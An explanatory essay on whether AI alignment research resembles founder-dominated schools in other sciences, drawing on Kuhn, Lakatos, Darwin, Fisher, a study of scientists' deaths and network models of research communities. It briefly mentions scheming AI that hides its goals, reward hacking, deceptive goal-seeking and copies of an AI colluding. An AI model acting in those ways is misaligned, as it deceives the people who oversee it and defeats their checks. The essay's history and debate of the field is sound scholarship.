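# Founder-dominated schools in other sciences as precedents for AI alignment research

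## Why alignment research is compared with founder-led schools

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers or users intend. This is difficult because people can rarely write down in full what they want. A system trained to earn a high score may earn it in a way its designers didn't have in mind, and they may not notice. Alignment researchers look for better ways to specify goals and to train systems to adopt them, and they try to check whether the training worked. More and more of this work happens at AI companies and nonprofits rather than universities.

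Alignment research is about twenty-five years old. A few people, most of them outside academic computer science, supplied its first problems and much of its vocabulary. Alignment researchers now disagree about whether these still help, and the debate draws on the history of other sciences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a team of researchers who compared current studies of "scheming" AI (systems that hide their goals) to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They think confirmation bias and insularity undermined that earlier work. Larger precedents are the schools that formed around a dominant founder, such as Freud's psychoanalysis or Chomsky's linguistics.

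### The founders and what they handed on

Concern about giving machines the wrong purpose is older than alignment research. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, traces it to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge forecast machines more intelligent than people and described the danger, but neither he nor Wiener built a research field around the problem.

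Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He turned to its dangers around 2000, the year he founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and argued that an AI able to improve its own design might soon surpass its makers. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the subject at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His 2003 paper popularized the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that uses everything within reach to make paperclips, its only goal. His book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Before about 2015, the small circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom included the economist Robin Hanson,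 who debated Yudkowsky on how sudden the transition to superhuman AI would be, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Much of their discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs, and later on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

Alignment's founders passed on a list of dangers and a sense of urgency. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) places the origin of the AI safety paradigm with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and connects several current research problems to their scenarios. It traces work on "negative side effects" to the paperclip maximizer, and work on "reward hacking", where a system exploits flaws in its scoring, to Yudkowsky's stories of deceptive goal-seeking. These lineages are plausible but loose. Engineers can observe reward hacking in ordinary training runs and would have had to deal with it regardless of who wrote about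 it first.

MIRI also passed on a research agenda, now called agent foundations, aimed at developing a mathematical theory of ideal agents before such AI systems existed. In 2015 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, described the approach as asking what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The reasoning was that if researchers could not say how a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power should reason about itself, they were not ready to align a real one.

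The field grew from about 2015. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a partial shift toward experiments on real systems that began around the time OpenAI was founded and a large funder, Open Philanthropy, arrived. The shift's main public advocate was Paul Christiano, who had himself written agent-foundations papers. Christiano urged researchers to prepare for "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful systems built from familiar methods without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. Ngo thinks events have borne out that forecast, but that Christiano never found a defensible research strategy to go with it. Ngo is not neutral, since he now favors a return to agent foundations, but the shift he describes is the main reason to doubt that the founders still run the field.

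### Four terms

A founder-dominated school is a group of researchers who take their problems, methods and standards largely from one or a few founders, whom they treat as authorities. Psychoanalysis in Freud's lifetime is the clearest example.

A founder effect is a feature of a field that comes from who happened to start it, not from later evidence. Biologists use the phrase for genes that are common in an isolated population only because its first few members carried them. Alignment researchers' habit of publishing on LessWrong is a small example. They gathered there because Yudkowsky wrote there, although the forum's speed is a good reason to stay. Wei Dai, a member of the early circle, has listed founder effects that he considers more harmful.

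Framing is the founders' choice of what the problem is, which terms describe it and what would count as a solution. In MIRI's agent foundations research, the problem was a future agent far more capable than people, the terms came largely from logic and decision theory, and the solution would be a theory of how such an agent reasons. Someone who starts from today's chatbots might instead treat alignment as measuring and reducing bad behavior. Halving how often a model misbehaves would be progress under that framing, but might not be under MIRI's.

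In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before looking at the data. An inherited prior is an assumption that newcomers adopt from a field's founders before testing it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, for most of the 2010s many people working on AI thought they might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction. A student who joined in 2012 could weigh the argument for that belief but had no comparable system to test it on.

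An inherited prior may be true, but some researchers have since moved away from this one. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Others are less reassured by the same models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that greater capability brings.

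### Normal science and the "pre-paradigmatic" label

Alignment researchers describe the state of their field with ideas from the American historian Thomas Kuhn. In "The Route to Normal Science", the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defines normal science as research firmly based on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. He calls such an achievement a paradigm if it is impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles, and normal science is the work of solving them.

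A field has schools before it has a paradigm. Kuhn writes that no single view of light prevailed before Newton, so every writer on optics had to build the subject from the ground up and argued with the other schools as much as he studied nature.

His more detailed example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the effects of rubbing as the basic facts, and put off studying conduction as long as it could. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. The fluid theory explained attraction and repulsion poorly, but it led several of its supporters to try to bottle the fluid. Those attempts in the early 1740s produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of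 how the jar worked did more than any other argument to make his theory the paradigm, although he never quite accounted for how two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Afterwards electricians stopped debating the fundamentals and built special equipment to study narrower problems. The profession ignored those who kept to older views. Franklin recorded that the Abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

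Kuhn also argues that nobody can sort facts without some prior belief about which ones matter. If the facts do not suggest that belief, an early school has to get it from a philosophy, another science, or "personal and historical accident". The last of these is very close to a founder effect, and Kuhn treats it as normal in young sciences. He is surprised that the initial differences between schools ever disappear. He quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion" in support of his view that a partly mistaken framework can still speed a field up.

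Alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not reached this point. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a definition by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, explains that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Much of Dovetail's work therefore consists of looking for definitions.

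Other evidence also supports the label. In 2023 Nora Ammann wrote a series of essays on what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) was still proposing basic rules, such as registering a study's design in advance and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence. The field's boundaries are also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and find that this view conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work.

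Critics call alignment research founder-dominated, while its own members say they agree on little. Both can be true if the founders passed on a framing of the problem but no paradigm. A newcomer can adopt their account of the danger and still have no accepted example of a solved problem to copy, whereas researchers studying electricity had Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar. It is less clear how well this describes the field since its turn to experiments, because people who test language models share many more methods than the early circle did.

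### Three views and five questions

There are three main views of how a dominant founder affects a young field. The first is that founders hold a field back, because newcomers absorb their assumptions and critics go unheard. The second is that a young field needs a founder's program, because without one its members collect facts at random and never stop arguing about first principles. The third is that a school's survival depends on organization, meaning whether it secures jobs, students, money and places to publish. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross developed the best-known theory of this kind. The views overlap, and a person could hold parts of each, but they differ on five questions.

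1. Was agreement enforced or earned? Researchers may agree because the evidence persuaded them or because dissent would have cost them their careers and friends. To tell which, a historian has to look at what happened to the dissenters and whether anyone answered their arguments. Freud's circle is the most direct test. The Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and the Chicago school of economics are harder to judge, since both had real successes to point to. In alignment, Transformer reports that a writer can join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, only after gaining "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not sufficient. Such a rule could select for quality, for like-mindedness, or for both at once.

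2. What loosened the founder's grip? It might be contrary evidence, a new instrument, a rival with better results, or simply the retirement of the old guard. Behaviorism and Chomsky's linguistics are the main tests here, because each school faced a challenge from people who built computer models of what it studied. The Copenhagen case shows how a question that most physicists had put aside came back, and cybernetics how a school can come apart without losing an argument. For alignment the obvious candidate is the language model. Ngo judges that Christiano was right to expect a much slower rise to superintelligence than Yudkowsky originally predicted, which is the sort of disagreement that only the arrival of capable systems could begin to settle.

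3. Can an inherited agenda be productive while partly wrong? Franklin's theory was. David Hilbert's program for the foundations of mathematics is the strongest case to examine, because its central aim failed and mathematicians still got a great deal out of the attempt. Behaviorism and Chicago economics test the same question in fields where failure is harder to prove. Much of the disagreement over agent foundations turns on it: the theory might yield concepts that researchers can use on neural networks, even if nobody ever builds the kind of agent it describes.

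4. Does private money shelter good ideas or shield bad ones? A patron can keep an unpopular idea alive until the evidence comes in, and can equally keep it alive after the evidence has gone against it. The schools that private patrons supported test this directly, and so does cybernetics, whose founders met at conferences that the Macy Foundation, a private medical charity, paid for. Alignment relies heavily on such money because US federal agencies have had little appetite for funding it. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls navigating transformative AI. Transformer, which reports the figure, is itself among the recipients.

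5. Does alignment resemble the precedents? No single case can answer this. It takes a comparison of who set the framing in each school, what held it in place, what loosened it and what survived, and then the same four facts about alignment. The evidence already points in more than one direction. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community by outside scholars, describes people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and who pass them on through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a forum discussion, one researcher rejects the charge of monoculture, having started work on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and in spite of disliking MIRI's approach. That is one person's testimony, though it agrees with Ngo's account of the years after 2015. There is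 also a difference of subject matter. Freud had patients and the behaviorists had laboratory animals, while alignment's founders wrote about machines that did not yet exist, so for most of the field's first two decades its members had little with which to check them.

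## The view that dominant founders hold a field back

The case against dominant founders starts with the persistence it takes to become one. Someone with an unpopular idea has to keep working on it, often for years, while respected colleagues explain why it is wrong. Most people would give up. A person who persists and wins learns that they can safely ignore objections, and by then they have enough standing to ignore them from anyone.

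Young and Weimer generalized this observation in *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary on the Growth of the Field* (2021). They argue that a scientist who has made one revolutionary advance often prevents the next, and that the field advances again only when that scientist retires or dies.

### How a revolutionary becomes an obstacle

On this view, a scientist who sets out to overturn an orthodoxy must believe wholly in the new idea and discount opponents, even when some of their arguments are good. Once the idea has become the new orthodoxy, the scientist defends it against the next dissenters with the same habits.

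A stubborn scientist who worked alone would do little damage. Young and Weimer cite Gregor Mendel, the friar whose pea experiments founded genetics, as a revolutionary who had almost no effect in his lifetime because he had no research community around him. A founder with a research community can influence what its members study and which results they take seriously.

Finally, founders shape how scientists argue. A revolutionary has to persuade colleagues to accept a new view of what counts as data and why they matter. Once colleagues accept it, critics must argue in its terms, because they have to presuppose a position to dissent from it. A reformer inside the school is even worse off, having to argue for the founder on general matters and against the founder on details. The founder's framing therefore survives even in the work of people who reject the founder's conclusions.

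Kuhn's account of normal science suggests that a dominant founder should help a field, since the founder's paradigm gives scientists their puzzles. Young and Weimer argue that founders instead hold a field back because followers feel loyalty and gratitude toward a great man, and guilt or fear about replacing him. They also concede that when a revolutionary leaves soon after the breakthrough, rival programs multiply quickly but few people explore the original idea in depth.

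Proponents of this view cite four cases: Freud, whose closest followers formed a secret Committee to protect his doctrines; Charles Darwin; the statistician Ronald Fisher; and Chomsky, whose own students were rebelling by the early 1970s. Darwin and Fisher are harder cases for the view, because evolutionary biology and statistics plainly made progress.

### Darwin and the missing theory of heredity

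Natural selection only works if offspring inherit useful variations. Darwin, like most of his contemporaries, thought that the traits of two parents blend. If so, when an animal with a useful new trait and its descendants all mate with ordinary partners, its offspring have half of the trait, its grandchildren have a quarter, and after ten generations less than a thousandth is left. Young and Weimer call this the swamping problem and credit it to Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer who reviewed *On the Origin of Species* in 1867.

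Mendel had published the solution a year earlier, showing that peas inherit traits in discrete units that do not blend. Young and Weimer contend that Darwin must have known of these experiments and failed to see their importance, and that biologists then neglected Mendel for at least thirty-five years because Darwin had not endorsed him. The X Club, a dining club of nine of Darwin's allies, supposedly protected Darwin's theory from revision much as the Committee protected Freud's.

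There is little evidence that Darwin knew of Mendel's work. In 1876 he cited Hoffmann, whose paper cites Mendel five times. But *Mendel and Darwin*, a specialist history, gives a qualified "no" to the question of whether Darwin ever read Mendel or read about him. Nobody has found credible evidence for the story that Darwin owned an offprint of Mendel's paper with its pages still uncut. The story probably grew out of a book on plant hybrids that Darwin did own. The book summarizes Mendel's experiments, but Darwin acquired it little more than a year before his death and never cut those pages.

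Reading Mendel might not have helped Darwin much. The historian Gregory Radick, in *That Darwin's theory would have become more widely accepted immediately*, calls it a myth that reading Mendel would have won Darwin quick acceptance. Darwin got a ratio close to Mendel's 3:1 in his own crosses and attached no significance to it.

Young and Weimer are also careless with facts. They say Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at roughly one million years, but the range he published in 1862 was 20 million to 400 million. They date the rediscovery of Mendel's work to 1900 in one place and 1910 in another. They give the traditional account of Jenkin's review, but at least one scholar now argues that later writers read the blending and swamping themes into it.

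The chronology is a stronger objection to the thesis than any of these errors. Darwin died in 1882 and biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, so more than half of the period of neglect came after Darwin's death. Biologists were also willing to depart from Darwin's views. From the 1880s to about 1920, most of them accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection was its main mechanism, and they developed several alternatives. Darwin himself was open to objections, and in 1871 he wrote that he had perhaps attributed too much to natural selection.

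The weaker claim that Darwin's ideas led naturalists to overlook Mendel might still be true. Darwin thought that evolution was continuous and that organisms could inherit acquired characteristics, and naturalists who shared those views had little reason to pay attention to Mendel's work. But this would be the influence of a theory, which doesn't depend on its author being alive.

### Fisher and the significance test

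Fisher's temperament fits the thesis far better. He gave researchers the significance test, in which they assume that a treatment has no effect (the null hypothesis), calculate how surprising their results would be if that were true, and reject the assumption if the results are surprising enough. Young and Weimer say that Fisher dominated statistics from 1915 to about 1955 and persuaded most social and biological scientists that this was the only acceptable form of inference. He opposed methods that did not rely on randomization, including case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't.

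Fisher was also a bully. When his rival Jerzy Neyman declined to teach only Fisher's views, Fisher replied that "from now on I shall oppose you in all my capacities". He had considerable power to do so. After leading members of the Royal Statistical Society attacked him at a meeting in December 1934, he could ignore them, partly because he edited his own journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*.

Yet Neyman and his collaborator Egon Pearson developed a competing theory of testing while Fisher was at the height of his power. Young and Weimer admit this, although they also list Thomas Bayes, who died in 1761, before Fisher was born, among the people Fisher failed to stop. They describe Fisher's test as a forced choice between the null hypothesis and a stated alternative, which statisticians usually credit to Neyman and Pearson. This suggests that the social sciences adopted a mixture of the two schools.

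Fisher's death did not end his influence on the field either. Young and Weimer concede that his personal research program ended with him in 1962, while applied researchers went on running significance tests. They blame him for holding back the "soft" sciences for at least 80 years, about twice as long as they say he dominated statistics. Teaching is a more likely cause of such a long delay. Both recall learning significance testing in graduate school as part of the folklore of science, with no hint that anyone disputed it. This is a clear example of an inherited prior, but teaching could maintain it without a living founder.

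Young and Weimer present their paper as an overview meant to make the thesis plausible, and as history it does no more than that. They chose four founders who seemed to fit the thesis, but did not look for founders who stayed active while their fields flourished, or ask how fast similar fields moved without a dominant figure.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin made that kind of comparison in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) to test Planck's principle, the claim that new ideas win because their opponents die, not because anyone persuades them. The physicist Max Planck had personal reasons for thinking so. He had failed to convince the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald that the second law of thermodynamics does not follow from the first, and he complained that nobody could get a hearing against men of such authority.

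The economists began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the relevant workforce, whom they selected for achievements such as large grants, high citation counts, membership in a national academy or early-career prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

Next they defined the fields these scientists left behind. For each paper a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used a search algorithm from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, to find other papers on the same topic. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations or coauthorship, so papers by the scientist's friends have no advantage. They counted each set of papers as a subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields with an average of about 76 papers each at the time of the scientist's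 death.

For comparison they took 31,142 subfields around elite scientists who were still alive. They matched them through the original papers, which had to come from the same journal and year and have similar numbers of authors and citations. The two scientists' ages could differ by no more than five years. The estimated effect of a death is then a difference between two differences:

effect = (change in subfields that lost a star) − (change in matched subfields over the same years)

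The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the gradual decline of an aging topic. Because the statistical model is exponential, a coefficient of *b* means a proportional change of e^*b* − 1. The coefficient for papers by scientists who had never written with the star was 0.082, an increase of about 8.6 percent. The estimates below leave out the star's own papers.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
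|---|---|
| By the star's past coauthors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the most-cited 1% of papers | +37.7% |
| By everyone else, in the least-cited quarter | −2.8% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| All papers | +5.2% (imprecise) |

The gap between coauthors and everyone else widened each year. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, followed the same pattern. The newcomers were mostly scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but used more recent ideas, many from outside it. Azoulay and colleagues describe the change as many small revolutions that left earlier approaches in place.

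Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a luminary was enough to keep outsiders away. Control of money and journals probably doesn't explain their absence, because only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH panel that judged grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. The pattern across subfields is consistent with deterrence. After a star's death, papers by non-coauthors rose by about 13 percent if the star had an above-average citation record, compared with about 4 percent, which could be chance, for other stars. Deterrence is still an inference from patterns like these, because nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away.

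Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 percent after the star's death if none of the surviving coauthors had recently served on an NIH panel, and did not measurably rise if some had. Newcomers also seemed to enter less readily where a subfield's members mostly wrote with one another or cited one another's work. Many of these differences are too uncertain to rely on individually, though nearly all are in the same direction. Together they suggest that control of resources matters after all, and that the star's associates hold it.

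This supports Young and Weimer's thesis better than Darwin or Fisher does, but most of the 452 scientists were leading figures in narrow topics and had not founded a school. The newcomers also did not produce more work in total, since they wrote fewer papers in the fields they had come from. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether science gained overall. They note that gatekeeping could help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results, but their data cannot show whether it does.

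They are cautious about other sciences too. Fields that depend on expensive shared equipment may favor insiders as successors, while fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change leaders more easily. They leave industrial research as an open question.

Earlier tests of Planck's principle asked whether established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. Hull and colleagues (1978) studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory, and Gorham (1991) and Levin and colleagues (1995) revisited the principle. Azoulay and colleagues report that such tests have given it little support. This need not conflict with their own results, because scientists of any age have much to lose by resisting a revolution on Darwin's scale, whereas in ordinary research an eminent person can discourage newcomers without being wrong about anything. Most of the effect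 they measured came from stars who died relatively young, and deaths at an advanced age made little difference. Stubbornness among older scientists is therefore probably the wrong explanation, even where a field does advance after a star's death.

### The complaint about alignment's founders

Wei Dai, whose complaint about harmful founder effects in alignment came up earlier, traces three of them to Yudkowsky and thinks they persist.

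1. The main plan is to race to build a "Friendly" AI, one that is safe and shares human values, before someone builds an unfriendly one.
2. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, is a solved problem. Researchers can postpone the question of which values to give an AI, but they must solve decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Decision theory thus becomes the most important open philosophical problem in the field.
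3. Academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs, but their problems are not that hard, and alignment researchers can solve the necessary ones while they build the AI.

Dai acknowledges that he had already worked on decision theory and benefited when the field declared it central, which he thinks may have weakened his objections. He also says that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to undo the first item.

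Other researchers dispute the list. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, replied that the field should both try to ban unfriendly AI and work as fast as possible on a safe kind. She thinks philosophers lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplies, and that a theory of agents would have to treat values and decisions together. Another researcher mostly accepted the first two items and thought the third was half right, because academic philosophy moves too slowly to help much.

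Decision theory is a rare case in which a suspected founder effect can be checked. Dai recalls that Yudkowsky once held back his own decision theory, gave hints about it, and had colleagues at his institute try to reconstruct it. None of them came close until Dai published a related theory that was partly a guess at Yudkowsky's. Dai infers that without Yudkowsky the subject would probably not have become central to AI safety. One respondent disagreed, arguing that people who think about digital minds and simulations would have reached similar ideas on their own.

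Dai's anecdote is decent evidence about where the interest in decision theory came from. It is much weaker evidence that this interest constrains anyone now, because Dai also observes that AI companies almost never mention decision theory in public. Some of their safety staff do discuss it privately, for instance when they consider whether copies of one AI system might collude.

Dai also argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, that early AI safety researchers paid too little attention to the possibility that alignment could not be solved in time unless governments or companies paused AI development. Some of them now support a pause but have not publicly acknowledged the mistake, so Dai expects others to repeat it.

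In the comments on *What just happened?*, Dai faults MIRI for planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo replies that Dai probably overstates the plan, and that it "failed gracefully" in any case, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and nobody was going to build anything until that was done. This is a fair defense of what MIRI did, but it does not cover people outside MIRI who took up the idea of a race to build a Friendly AI and skipped the first step.

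A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Nate Soares, estimated that a new field needs 30 to 40 years to outgrow its founders' errors and settle into normal science. In the commenter's account, the first visionaries attract talented young people, who spend years adding details to the visionaries' models, and serious criticism takes another 20 to 30 years to appear. The commenter could think of no field that had gone faster. The commenter put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years and said it had at least 25 to 35 years to go, though subtracting that age from 30 to 40 years leaves 15 to 30.

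The comment names no fields and cites no data, so its estimate is mostly an impression. In two cases already discussed, the turn away from the founder began sooner than the estimate. Chomsky's students were in revolt about fifteen years after his first book, and alignment's partial turn away from MIRI's approach began around 2015, also about fifteen years after Yudkowsky founded the institute. This doesn't show that alignment has outgrown its founders' errors, since people can reject a research agenda and keep the assumptions behind it.

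In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, the essayist Alexey Guzey proposes the most drastic remedy, telling newcomers to discard the field's history, stop reading its literature and think for themselves. He compares early alignment writing to alchemy, which failed for centuries until better techniques and a more modest goal turned it into chemistry. He dates the equivalent change in alignment to a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, who found a way to learn something about what a language model "believes" without human labels. His practical advice is milder, since he suggests that newcomers write down their own thoughts for an hour a day until they run out, and only then read other people's work.

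Azoulay and colleagues' results give this some support. After a star's death, the growth in outsiders' work came entirely from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield. But those outsiders were trained scientists who brought in recent work from neighboring fields and applied it to questions the subfield already considered important. Guzey makes an exception for Christiano's work on training AI systems from human feedback, which came from inside the community whose writings he wants newcomers to skip.

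## The view that a young field needs its founders' program

Good theories often fail their first tests, so researchers who drop every theory that fails will drop good ones too. This is a reason to doubt Guzey's view that newcomers should begin again from their own ideas. Kuhn made the related argument that normal science frees a community to study narrow problems in depth. The philosopher Imre Lakatos defended persistence more directly and offered a test for when it has gone on too long.

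### Protecting a program from its first failures

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos argued that scientists need not reject a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer combines Newton's laws with assumptions about the planet's mass, the other bodies nearby and the accuracy of the telescope. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of these laws or assumptions is wrong, but the observation doesn't show which.

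Lakatos therefore judged research programs instead of single theories. A research program is a series of theories that share a core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the other assumptions around it, which Lakatos called the "protective belt". They also have a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with one planet circling a fixed sun, then let the sun move, then added more planets, and knew at each stage that the model was still too simple. He could ignore many failed predictions because he expected the next version to deal with them.

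Scientists can abandon a correct theory by giving up too soon. Newton's theory seemed to account for only about half of the rate at which the moon's orbit rotates, and in 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravitation to fix this. Less than two years later he repeated the calculation more exactly and found that the original law gave the right answer. Uranus also strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet must be. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. In that case Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

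Astronomers could not have learned from any single failure that Mercury's case was different from Uranus's, so Lakatos judged a program by its record over time. A program is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions and some of them come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain facts that others have already found. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted revolution in the most industrialized countries and then explained why it had not come.

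The test has no deadline, and Lakatos thought it could not have one, because stale programs sometimes recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, counted against the idea for a century, until chemists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit forbids nothing. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a failing program if they admit how badly it is doing, but that journals and funders may reasonably turn them down. That is a sensible answer for an individual scientist, but it doesn't settle how many members of a community should stay.

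### Dividing researchers between programs

Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do better if some of its members work on a method that everyone, including them, considers inferior.

For example, suppose ten researchers can use a strong method, which has at most a 60 percent chance of solving their problem, or a weak one, which has at most a 30 percent chance. One researcher gives a method half its maximum chance, two give it three quarters, and each additional researcher halves the remaining gap. If all ten use the strong method, their chance of success is about 60 percent. If four of them switch to the weak method, the strong one still has about a 59 percent chance, and the chance that at least one method works rises to about 71 percent, assuming the two succeed or fail independently.

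Researchers who only want to use the best method will never divide themselves this way, but ambitious ones might. Suppose that those who use a successful method share the credit equally. With all ten on the strong method, each can expect 6 percent of a prize, while the first to leave can expect 15 percent. Researchers will keep moving until seven are on the strong method and three on the weak one, which gives a 70 percent chance of success. Kitcher argued that "impure" motives such as desire for fame can make a community more rational than its members. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens made a similar case for giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society, so rewarding only the first draws people toward programs in roughly the right proportions.

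This is a good argument for letting a founder's followers persist when most of the field disagrees with them. It doesn't justify a school that takes over the whole field, because then the dissenters are the minority whose work the community needs.

### Zollman's model

In Kitcher's model, everyone knows how promising each method is. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman asked what happens when researchers have to find this out, using a model adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

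1. Researchers choose between an established method, which they know works half the time, and a new method that may be slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each researcher starts with a random level of confidence that the new method is better.
3. In each round, those who are more than 50 percent confident try the new method. The others use the old one.
4. Researchers see their own results and those of their neighbors in the network, and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

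If everyone's confidence in the new method falls below 50 percent, nobody tries it again. The group then gets no more evidence, so if the new method was better, the group stays wrong forever.

Suppose the new method works with probability 0.501 if it is better and 0.499 if it is worse. After *k* successes in *n* trials, a researcher's odds that it is better are:

new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(2*k* − *n*)

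A researcher who is 53 percent confident that a new method is better might run 1,000 trials and get 480 successes. A result at least that bad happens about one time in ten even when the new method is better. The researcher's confidence falls to 49 percent, low enough to abandon the method. In a fully connected group, everyone sees this result, and unless someone else's good luck offsets it, everyone who began between 50 and 54 percent gives up too. If the researchers form a ring, only two neighbors see it and the rest keep testing.

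Zollman found this trade-off in his simulations. Fully connected groups agreed faster than groups connected in a ring, but settled on the worse method more often. The most reliable networks of six researchers had few links.

His second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most doctors lost interest in the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that does not show the bacterium responsible. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, someone might have kept looking for the bacteria.

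The 2010 paper also contains the best formal argument for stubbornness. Zollman gave some groups much stronger initial beliefs, so that one bad result could not change anyone's mind. Well-connected groups then did well because their members kept testing both methods long enough to learn which was better. But disagreement benefits a community only if it eventually ends. When he combined strong beliefs with few links, members went on disagreeing long after they should have settled, and the groups did badly.

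### How narrow the result is

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with many more settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Sparse networks did better only when the problem was hard, meaning the group was small, each researcher collected little data and the two methods were almost equally good. Otherwise, more communication did no harm and made learning faster. They concluded that telling real scientists to communicate less would be bad advice.

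The range is narrow because chance easily hides a very small difference between two methods but rarely hides a large one. If their success rates differ by 0.001, the better method produces one extra success in 1,000 trials, while chance typically moves the count by about 16. The difference takes roughly a million trials to stand out. If the rates differ by 0.1, 1,000 trials produce about 100 extra successes, and hardly anyone who sees that result will choose the wrong method.

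Later simulations gave similar results. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) used records of real social contacts that changed over time, and ran each network 10,000 times. Groups reached the wrong consensus only in isolated cases, all in the fully connected network and on the harder problems, although the size of the networks probably explains why the others never did. Random networks often broke into small, disconnected groups, some of which never tried the uncertain method because none of their members happened to believe in it at the start.

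A young science may well be one of the hard cases, with few researchers, little data and no method that is clearly best. Nobody has measured a real field closely enough to confirm this, and the model can't show that a particular founder's program deserves protection.

### When everyone is stubborn about the same thing

Zollman's stubborn researchers helped their community because he drew their beliefs at random, so some favored one method and some the other. Members of a founder-dominated school, however, take many of their beliefs from the same person. In the 2007 model, the chance that ten researchers all start out doubting the new method is one in 1,024 if they are independent, but one in two if they all copy a founder.

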